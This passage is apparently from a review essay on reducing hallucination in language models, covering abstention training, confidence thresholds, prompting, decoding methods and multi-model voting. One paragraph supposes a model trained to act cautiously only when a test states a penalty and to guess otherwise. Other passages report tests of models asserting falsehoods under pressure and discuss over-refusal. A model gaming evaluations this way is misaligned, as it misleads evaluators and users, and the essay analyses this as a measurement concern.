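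The result does support Kalai and colleagues' claim that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. A model that knows no Māori can reliably say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has the harder task of judging how likely each of its answers is to be right. So a small model can be well calibrated, and a larger one won't necessarily become well calibrated by learning more facts.

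A model that states its confidence is more flexible than one trained to abstain at a fixed threshold. It can serve both a hospital that hides answers below 95% confidence and a quiz app that shows every answer. But numerical confidence can be awkward in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model saying it is 1/365 certain of a birthday, where a person would just say they don't know.

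### Whether reasoning training harms abstention

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers. These problems nearly always have a solution, so the models get little practice in recognising ones that don't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations and outdated information. Reasoning fine-tuning worsened abstention by 24% on average, and it did so even in mathematics and science, the fields in which developers had trained the reasoning models most directly. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

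A later paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but often answer unsolvable problems anyway instead of saying they can't be solved. If that is right, the failure comes less from a missing ability than from what training rewards, and it should be fixable.

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and o4-mini on 1%, though both are reasoning models. This also shows that reasoning training doesn't prevent a model from abstaining, although it may make abstention worse when the reward does nothing to preserve it. However, SimpleQA only includes questions with known answers, which the model may lack, whereas many AbstentionBench questions have no good answer for anyone.

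Newer models also seem to be improving on questions with false premises, such as one that asks why a company did something it never did. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded honestly to 80.0% of such questions, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder than in earlier system cards, so comparing these scores with the older ones wouldn't measure how fast models improved.

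The same system card reports a separate test for input hallucinations, in which a model misrepresents what it has been given. It may claim to have a tool that the developer never provided, or describe the contents of a missing file. The right response is to say that the tool or file isn't there, which requires no knowledge of the world. Another test, MASK, measures whether pressure can make a model assert things it believes to be false. Mythos Preview resisted in 95.4% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 90.3%. Such assertions are closer to lying than to hallucinating, and a reward for admitting ignorance wouldn't necessarily affect them.

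### What OpenAI reports about factuality in 2026

Laboratories disclose more about their results than about the training behind them, and their figures need careful reading. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. Van Weelie (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* that, in the company's own evaluation, responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

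The update also made answers shorter and more direct, and a shorter answer has fewer chances to be wrong. Suppose each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false. An answer with 20 claims then has an 18.2% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with six claims has a 5.9% chance. The share of answers with an error would fall by 68% even though each claim was no more reliable. Shorter answers may not explain Sol's improvement, but this measure can't rule them out. Reporting the error rate per claim alongside the average number of claims would separate the effect of shorter answers from that of more reliable claims.

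OpenAI's announcement of a cheaper model, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, calls it "a significant step up on factuality and coding". The company's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers the same model and lists both hallucinations and performance in cases flagged by users among its evaluations. Flagged cases come from real use, but they leave out every error that no user noticed, and users tend to miss plausible falsehoods.

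Published figures can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised several of GPT-6 Astra's results between the first and final versions of its launch post, and that the hallucination figure was among the most notable changes. A spokesperson told the magazine that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run, and that the corrections gave the company's best estimate. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a gap of two or three points between models in a launch post is weak evidence that one hallucinates less.

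### The cost in useful answers

The most common objection to all these methods is that they cause over-refusal, where a model withholds answers it would have got right. With a confidence threshold of 90%, a model that is 80% confident on each of 100 questions abstains on all of them, and the user loses 80 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. The problem was milder in the fine-tuning experiment by Becker and colleagues, where the more cautious model made far fewer unsupported claims but only about half as many supported ones.

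Part of the answer is that the threshold was too high for that user. Someone looking for ideas to check may want *t* = 0.3, and someone calculating a dose may want 0.99. Over-refusal does the most harm when a developer trains a model to use one level of caution for everybody. The developer can avoid this by training the model to state its confidence or to adjust properly to a threshold given in the prompt.

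A model that can narrow a date only to autumn can answer "sometime in autumn", which is true and more useful than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and abstained) don't capture such partial answers, or responses in which the model hedges, leaves out a doubtful detail or asks what the user meant. If the reward treats all of these as abstentions, training doesn't favor the more useful ones. This is arguably a bigger problem with current methods than the choice of penalty, because most real requests are for more than a single fact.

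### Whether confidence carries over to new subjects

So far, there is fairly encouraging evidence that a model trained to recognise its limits in one subject can also do so in others. Wu and colleagues trained a small model only on mathematics, and its calibration error on SimpleQA was about the same as those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. The benefits of *R-Tuning* and RLCR also carried over to tasks outside their training.

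However, a model can have low calibration error without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 5% of questions right and always states 5% confidence is perfectly calibrated. For a model with low accuracy, a better test is whether its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Generalizing from mathematics to short factual questions is also a smaller step than generalizing to the vague or ill-posed questions on AbstentionBench, where the model has to notice a fault in the question itself.

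### Whether new scoring would change what developers train for

Kalai and colleagues argue that better training methods will spread slowly while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They think a separate hallucination test does little when hundreds of other tests give credit only for right answers. They want to add stated confidence thresholds to the established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. The thresholds are still needed when a model can use search, because right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

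OpenAI's models are a partial counterexample. The company released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which had lower accuracy but a much lower error rate, while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards. Developers evidently have other reasons to reduce errors, such as customer complaints. AA-Omniscience, which penalises errors, was introduced in late 2025, and the hallucination rates of Google's leading models on it have fallen steeply since. That fits the argument, but commercial pressure or better training methods could equally well have caused the fall.

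Developers could also exploit tests that state a threshold by training a model to be careful when the prompt mentions a penalty and to guess otherwise. Such a model would score well but still hallucinate in ordinary use, because users rarely state a penalty. Testers could detect this by asking the same questions with and without the stated threshold and comparing the error rates.

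## Prompts and decoding rules that change how the model answers

A user can change how often a model guesses by changing the prompt, without retraining the model or giving it documents. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions with no instructions about guessing. It got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong.

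The instruction led the model to answer about 62 more questions in every 100, and only about six of those extra answers were right. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers were right. The model therefore had a usable sign of which questions it was likely to get wrong, and one line in the prompt overrode it. The methods below are meant to have the opposite effect. They assume that the model has either learned the fact or has some sign that it hasn't, and that its usual way of answering makes poor use of this.

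| Method | Sample prompt | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to abstain | "What is the higher heating value of coal coke? If you don't know, say so." | The model abstains instead of guessing 28.0 |
| Confidence threshold | "Answer only if you are at least 75% sure. Otherwise reply 'I abstain'." | The model answers at 90% confidence and abstains at 60% |
| Quotation or source | "Copy the line of the attached table that gives the value, then answer. If no line gives it, say so." | The figure comes from the table, not from memory |
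| Step-by-step reasoning | "What is the value per metric tonne? Write out the conversion first." | The model recalls 24.8 per short ton, multiplies by 1.102 and answers 27.3 |
| Smaller questions | "Which holds more heat, coke or anthracite? Find each value separately, then compare them." | A gap in one of the two facts becomes visible |
| Warning | "These notes may contain errors. Point out anything you can't confirm." | The model questions an invented lab test instead of interpreting it |

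### Permission to say "I don't know"

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested three prompts on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The first simply asked the question. The second told the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The third, the I-CALM prompt, asked for a confidence score, announced a payoff for each outcome (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining), and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The published rates imply these results per 100 questions:

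| Model | Plain question | Permission to abstain | I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 right, 52 wrong | 23 right, 6 wrong | 36 right, 20 wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 right, 44 wrong | 48 right, 23 wrong | 48 right, 23 wrong |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 right, 66 wrong | 0 right, 0 wrong | 22 right, 23 wrong |

Permission to abstain removed almost 90% of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, but also half of its right ones. With the same permission, Llama 3 8B answered only about one question in 500. The I-CALM prompt prevented these extremes. Gemini gave almost the same numbers of right and wrong answers with I-CALM as with the single line about not knowing, though with I-CALM it was somewhat better at abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. Developers therefore need to test even a simple instruction on the model that will receive it.

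The models did not use the payoffs to calculate whether to answer. The announced values make answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which raises that threshold to 99.4%. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were false barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. They also tried a reward of 40 for abstaining, which makes abstaining the better choice at any confidence. The model still answered 68% of the questions it was able to get right.

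### Stated confidence thresholds

The largest models respond loosely to a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested four of them on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. The net score is the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

| Model | Right, no rule stated | Right, told to guess | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, 50% threshold stated |
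|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 46 | 7 | 14 |

Stating the threshold raised every model's net score. When told to guess, Claude Opus 4.5 also gave nine more right answers per 100 questions, which it had previously withheld. The models nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

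Small open models hardly respond to the threshold given in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the same 500 questions, using several prompt wordings. Every prompt in the table stated or implied a threshold of 75%, except the one that gave permission to abstain without a threshold.

| Wording | Average share of questions on which the models abstained |
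|---|---|
| The rule as Kalai and colleagues word it | 20% |
| The same rule expressed as penalty points | 24% |
| Two paraphrases | 35% and 10% |
| The rule plus a request for brevity | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

With the last wording, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the extra line, raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less, although the rule requires them to abstain more. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is following the threshold.

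The last wording also greatly reduced the number of correct answers. The models answered only 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right, or about eight right answers per 100 questions. When told never to abstain, they got 35% to 61% right, depending on the model. The models' judgments of their own answers provided much of the information needed to decide better when to answer. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted its response into a probability using questions with known answers, and had a program apply the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this system answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while models given the prompt answered 7% with 82% accuracy. The advantage depended on calibrating with similar questions, and the program sometimes did worse than the prompt when the calibration questions came from a different dataset.

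A prompt wording that works on one model may not work on another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a threshold prompt written for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases tried next, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was set at 100%.

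### Warnings about false details in the prompt

Sometimes the user's question contains a falsehood. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short clinical cases, each with one fabricated detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives the examples of a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". A response counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail.

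Six models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average. A one-line caution that the input might contain inaccuracies reduced the average to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, as expected if a false detail in the input makes elaborating on it the most probable response.

The warning clearly helps, but every case in the evaluation contained a fabrication, so the results can't show how often the warning makes a model doubt a rare but real medical test. Newer models may still need the warning. According to *Clinical AI hallucination*, a summary of the research by the software vendor Respan, a follow-up using the same method found that GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases without the warning, a higher rate than GPT-4o's.

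A model's answer can also depend on the user's tone. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on false or controversial claims in English, French and Spanish. Some prompts introduced a claim with "Could it be true that" and others with "I firmly believe that". Ten models were significantly worse at rejecting claims that the user stated confidently, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. Users who want a claim checked can reduce this risk by asking a neutral question.

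### Instructions to be brief

Developers often ask for short answers to save time and money. When Le Jeune and colleagues added instructions such as "Answer the question briefly", 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Some of the questions came from satirical articles, including one that asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A model limited to a few words can name a country but needs more room to explain that the plan is fictional.

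Asking for short answers also discourages abstention, as the 9% in Moon's table shows, and can even undo training to abstain. Moon trained a model to abstain unless its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold. With the threshold at 75%, it answered only 1% of the questions. When he put "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question, it answered 93% to 94% of them. Developers who train a model to abstain therefore need to test it with the other instructions their product will use.

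Short answers have fewer chances to include an error. A prompt can keep this benefit by limiting the answer to the points the user needs, as long as it also says that the model may take as much space as it needs to reject the question or express doubt.

### Requests for a quotation or a source

Asking for an exact quotation works best when the source is in the prompt. If the model must copy the line containing "24.8" from a table before answering, that figure becomes more probable in the answer. A program can also search the table for the copied line and reject the response if the line isn't there. A genuine quotation may still not support the answer, so someone has to compare the two.

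If a prompt asks for a source but doesn't supply a document, the model has to recall a reference it may never have learned. On HalluHard, the sources Claude Opus 4.5 gave when it couldn't search were often missing or wrongly described. Asking for a source makes an answer easier to check, but it can also lead the model to invent a reference for a false statement. The prompt should therefore let the model say it can't name a source.

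### Step-by-step reasoning and smaller questions

A model that answers at once has to compute the result before it writes the first token. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user instructs the model to write intermediate steps, so it can use each result in the next step. The conversion to metric tonnes is a good case for this, because the model may recall both numbers but multiply them incorrectly if it doesn't write out the steps. Reasoning models write intermediate steps by default, so the instruction should matter less for them.

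*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, a 2025 preprint, found that chain-of-thought prompting reduced hallucination rates on medical tasks, but many errors remained. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less when reasoning.

But longer reasoning contains more claims, and each one can be wrong. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, it will get all five right only 77% of the time. Reasoning is a good remedy for errors of calculation and logic, but a poor one for missing facts. A model that wrongly recalls 28.0 for coke will multiply by 1.102 and report 30.9, and the working will make the answer look more reliable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning can also make a model worse at abstaining.

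Splitting a question into steps can help a model account for its own uncertainty. Moon cites an experiment in which models got better at deciding when to abstain after researchers separated the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out which choice had the better expected score. Similarly, when Zong and colleagues removed the request for a confidence score from their prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of questions instead of 56% and became worse at choosing which ones to answer.

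Moon also tried giving the models the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 small models averaged 0.037. When he removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182. Small models seem to follow the rule less closely when they see a specific answer, which is a reason to make the decision in a separate step or leave it to a program.

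### How a decoding rule picks the next token

A prompt changes the probabilities that the model computes. A decoding rule changes what happens to them afterwards. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens)

Here *T* is the temperature. Suppose that, at *T* = 1, the candidates for the heating value of coke are 24.8 with a probability of 50%, 28.0 with 40% and 25.1 with 10%. (Treating each figure as one token keeps the arithmetic simple.) At *T* = 0.5, the probabilities become 60%, 38% and 2%. Greedy decoding, which is equivalent to *T* = 0, always picks 24.8. Other rules draw at random, often after discarding the least probable tokens.

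Changing the temperature never changes the order of candidate tokens, but contrastive decoding can reverse it. This is because contrastive decoding compares two sets of probabilities and favours the tokens whose probability rises most from one to the other.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding is for cases where the right answer is in the prompt but the model's memory pulls it towards another one. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced the method. The model computes the next token twice, once with the document and once without it, and the rule combines the results:

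new probability ∝ p(with document) × [p(with document) / p(without document)]^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one. The setting α controls the strength of the correction, and at zero the rule is the same as ordinary decoding. Suppose that the model remembers 28.0 but the user has supplied a table that gives 24.8. With α set to 1:

| Candidate | Without the table | With the table | Ratio | Product | New probability |
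|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | 5% | 40% | 8.00 | 3.20 | 89% |
| 28.0 | 80% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.31 | 9% |
| 25.1 | 15% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.07 | 2% |

The table made 24.8 eight times more probable, but 28.0 was still the more probable answer. The rule scores an answer higher when the table has made it more probable, so it puts 24.8 first, and it would favor a wrong figure in the same way if the table contained one.

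Context-aware decoding can also amplify meaningless shifts caused by irrelevant documents. Suppose a page about steel prices lowers the probability of 24.8 from 70% to 60% and raises that of 28.0 from 6% to 12%. With the page, 24.8 is still five times as likely as 28.0 under ordinary decoding, but only about twice as likely under context-aware decoding.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) lists the method's lack of adaptation as a weakness. It describes a later algorithm that uses the size of the difference between the two predictions as a sign of the document's relevance. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes another form of contrastive decoding and cites "no-worse" context-aware decoding, a 2026 method by Tao and Agrawal. The basic method is also slower because it computes two predictions for every token.

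### Contrasting layers and editing activations

A decoding rule can compare parts of the model when there is no document to use for comparison. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and a program can turn an early layer's output into a rough prediction of the next token. *DoLa* (2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", relies on the idea that factual knowledge affects the prediction mostly in certain layers, so it favours tokens that gain probability between an earlier layer and the last one. If the probability of 28.0 rises from 30% to 45% and that of 24.8 rises from 5% to 40%, the rule picks 24.8 because its probability has grown eightfold.

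In its original tests, DoLa made Meta's LLaMA models more truthful and slowed them only slightly. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than current ones. If a model has learned a falsehood, the false token can also gain probability in the late layers, and DoLa would then favour it.

Activation editing changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. Activations are the numbers that the layers pass on as they process a text. A developer can record them for answers that are right and for answers that are wrong, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, *v*. During later answers, a program adds a multiple of this direction to the activations *h* at a chosen layer:

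h′ = h + αv

The same technique can target uncertainty instead of truth. Zong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ji and colleagues that treats expressed uncertainty as such a direction and adjusts it to reduce hallucinations. This may affect abstention, since Moon cites evidence from one model that confidence causally drives the choice to abstain. But too strong a push may make the model abstain on everything or write badly, so developers have to tune α for each model.

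Context-aware decoding needs the probabilities of all candidate tokens, and the other two methods need access to the model's layers. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude generally don't provide these, so outside developers can use the methods only on models with downloadable weights.

### When the model never learned the fact

None of these methods can supply a fact that is in neither the model nor the prompt. Contrasting the model's layers cannot recover a missing fact, and changing the wording or temperature only produces a different guess. A model may still guess even when the prompt allows it to abstain, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai.

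The I-CALM experiments measured this limit by asking each model for its best guess after every abstention. Counting those guesses, the share of wrong answers across all questions changed only modestly between prompts. The prompts changed which answers the user saw but had little effect on how many the model could get right. Zong and colleagues also split the questions by how well known their subjects were. The error rate among the answers given fell more for obscure subjects, where knowledge was scarce, than for popular ones.

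## Combining several answers or several models

If a model gives the correct heating value of coal coke, 24.8, nine times out of ten and 28.0 the tenth time, a program can remove most of the errors by asking several times and keeping the most frequent answer. Like lowering the temperature, this reduces random errors but not mistakes the model makes consistently. Combining different models may also fix consistent mistakes, because a second model may have learned the figure that the first one got wrong.

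### Voting, consensus and debate

In self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, a program samples one model many times, usually with step-by-step reasoning, and takes the most common final answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. When the model gives a one-word answer without reasoning, this adds little to setting the temperature to zero, since both tend to produce the model's most probable answer. Voting has an advantage when several lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. Suppose a model's most probable line of reasoning has a probability of 35% and ends in a wrong answer, while three others, at 25%, 22% and 18%, end in the right one. Always following the most probable line gives the wrong answer, but 65% of samples are right, so a vote over many samples almost always gives the right answer.

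A vote can also combine different models. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) generated 40 answers per question, split evenly among the models in a team. They grouped the answers that meant the same thing and returned the answer from the largest group. Grouping is easy for multiple-choice and numerical answers. For free text, another model has to judge which answers are equivalent, and two long answers with 20 claims each will rarely match as a whole.

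A consensus rule is stricter than a vote because it accepts an answer only if every member gives it. Otherwise, the system abstains or passes the question to a person. In a debate, the models answer separately, then read one another's answers and arguments and revise their own. After one or more rounds, a vote or a judge picks the final answer.

### Three voters who err independently

Suppose three voters are each wrong on 20% of questions, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that voters who are wrong on the same question all give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote.

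| Voters who are right | Probability | Majority vote | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.8³ = 51.2% | Right | Right |
| Two | 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% | Right | No answer |
| One | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 9.6% | Wrong | No answer |
| None | 0.2³ = 0.8% | Wrong | Wrong |

With three voters, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single voter. With five, it is wrong 5.8% of the time. If all three voters must agree, they answer only 52% of the questions, but only 1.5% of those answers are wrong.

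Voting can also increase the error rate. By the same arithmetic, if each of the three is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time. But the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right date 40% of the time and no single wrong date more than 10% of the time, the right date will nearly always win a vote over many answers.

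### Random slips on easy questions

Some errors on simple tasks come close to this ideal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November, tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But the questions come in groups of four close variants, and to pass a group, a model had to answer every variant correctly on each of four tries. By that standard, these five models passed only 85.8% of the groups on average. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

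A vote can help only with the second half. For example, in 42 of 132 failures by small models on simple text tasks, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. If that happens independently on one try in six, a vote over three tries cuts the error rate from 16.7% to 7.4%.

The published results also give an upper limit on what voting could achieve. A method that picks one of four attempts can be right only if at least one of them is right, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions where that happens.

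| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Most that picking among four could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 1.9 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 10.6 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 14.9 points |

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on these questions barely vary between attempts. When it fails a question, it nearly always fails it again, so asking four times wastes money. The small models' results vary much more, and they have more to gain from repeated attempts.

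Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that voting across models would have limits. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although most had no trouble with the other three. However, the study did not test voting, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images rather than false statements about the world.

### How shared errors weaken a vote

The chance that two models are both wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on their error correlation, ρ. If ρ is zero, the errors are independent. A higher ρ means that the models tend to fail on the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

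both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models with error rates of 10% and 5% err independently, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions. At ρ = 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 2 percentage points, so the total is about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model also fails on every question the better model gets wrong.

This matters when one model checks the other. If their errors are independent, the weaker model correctly answers 90% of the questions the better model gets wrong, and the disagreement reveals the error. At ρ = 0.3, this happens for only about half of those questions, even though neither model's accuracy has changed.

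Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

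Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong when the key is wrong. But faulty keys would hardly explain why two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

A common approximation shows what correlation does to a large group. For the purpose of averaging out errors, *n* equally correlated voters are worth about

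n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models on a mixture of standard questions. By this formula, the 15 are worth two independent voters, and adding more could never bring the number above 2.2. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kohli, in which a panel of nine leading models acting as judges carried about two votes' worth of information.

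### Mixing model families

Choosing models from different developers seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true. They took each verdict either from the model's text or from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The comparison of families uses two kinds of probe.

| | Same family | Different families |
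|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation each time, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell slightly with one kind of probe and rose slightly with the other. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

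The formula helps explain why. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. A developer should therefore look for accurate models first, and use low error correlation only to choose among models of similar accuracy. Because these results come from probes, results for written answers might differ somewhat.

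### The co-failure ceiling

The upper limit for four attempts by one model also applies to a group of models. If every member is wrong, no vote or router (a program that chooses which model should answer) can return the right answer. Chen calls the share of such questions β, the co-failure rate, so:

accuracy of any vote or router ≤ 1 − β

Chen measured β in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, though not every model took every test. The science questions come from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level benchmark.

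| Questions | Models | All wrong | Best model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 5.2% (17 of 330) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 7.9% (5 of 63) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0% (0 of 130) | 84.6% | 100% |

The counts are small, so the rates are uncertain. For mathematics, the 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

The ceiling of 100% for science is mostly an effect of the format. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. Chen removed the options from 79 of the same questions and asked them again. At least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly in multiple-choice form, but without the options there were ten (12.7%) that no model answered correctly. Most people who use a chatbot don't give it four options, so the result without options is probably a better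 guide to ordinary use.

Pairwise correlations can't replace a direct measurement of β. Consider three models, A, B and C, and four questions in two different cases:

| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are identical. But the ceiling is 100% in case 1 and 75% in case 2. The majority is right on only one question in case 1 and on three in case 2, so the group with the lower ceiling does better by majority vote. A high ceiling means that at least one model gives the right answer on most questions, but that answer may well be in the minority.

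Estimates from pairwise correlations tend to understate how often all the models fail on the same question. A standard statistical model based on these correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the mathematics questions, less than half the actual 5.2%. Chen attributes the difference to questions that are hard for every model.

A simple example shows how such questions limit a vote. Suppose each model is wrong 20% of the time, as before, but all the models fail together on 10% of questions. On the rest, each is wrong independently 11.1% of the time. The pairwise correlation is then 0.44, close to the 0.46 that Chen measured. The majority of three voters is now wrong 13.1% of the time, instead of the 10.4% expected if all errors were independent. Adding more voters brings this close to 10%, but never below it.

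Routers pick a single model for each question, so they could in principle use knowledge that only a minority of the models have. Chen tested four routers, and the best captured only 9% of the possible gain over the best single model, which is not distinguishable from zero. One of the four, GPT-5-mini with a short description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall. The wording of a question apparently gives little indication of which model will answer it correctly.

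### Unequal members and the choice of baseline

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, had 15 models answer 305 multiple-choice questions without search. The majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models share their errors. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

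But the individual scores average about 75%, so the vote was almost ten points better than the average model. It would have ranked fifth among the 15. Voting was therefore a better choice than picking a model at random, but a worse one than using the best model if it was already known.

Correlated errors explain much of the result. If 15 models that are each wrong 25% of the time made independent errors, the majority would be wrong on only 1.7% of questions, compared with the actual 15.7%. Unequal accuracy can also make a vote worse than its best member, even when errors are independent. Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and two others are each wrong 30% of the time. The two weaker models are both wrong on 9% of questions, and the best model is wrong together with exactly one of them on another 4.2%. The majority is therefore wrong on 13.2% of questions, compared with 10% for the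 best model alone.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time, so Manrique and colleagues are too generous when they interpret the result as a sign that the group as a whole knows the answers.

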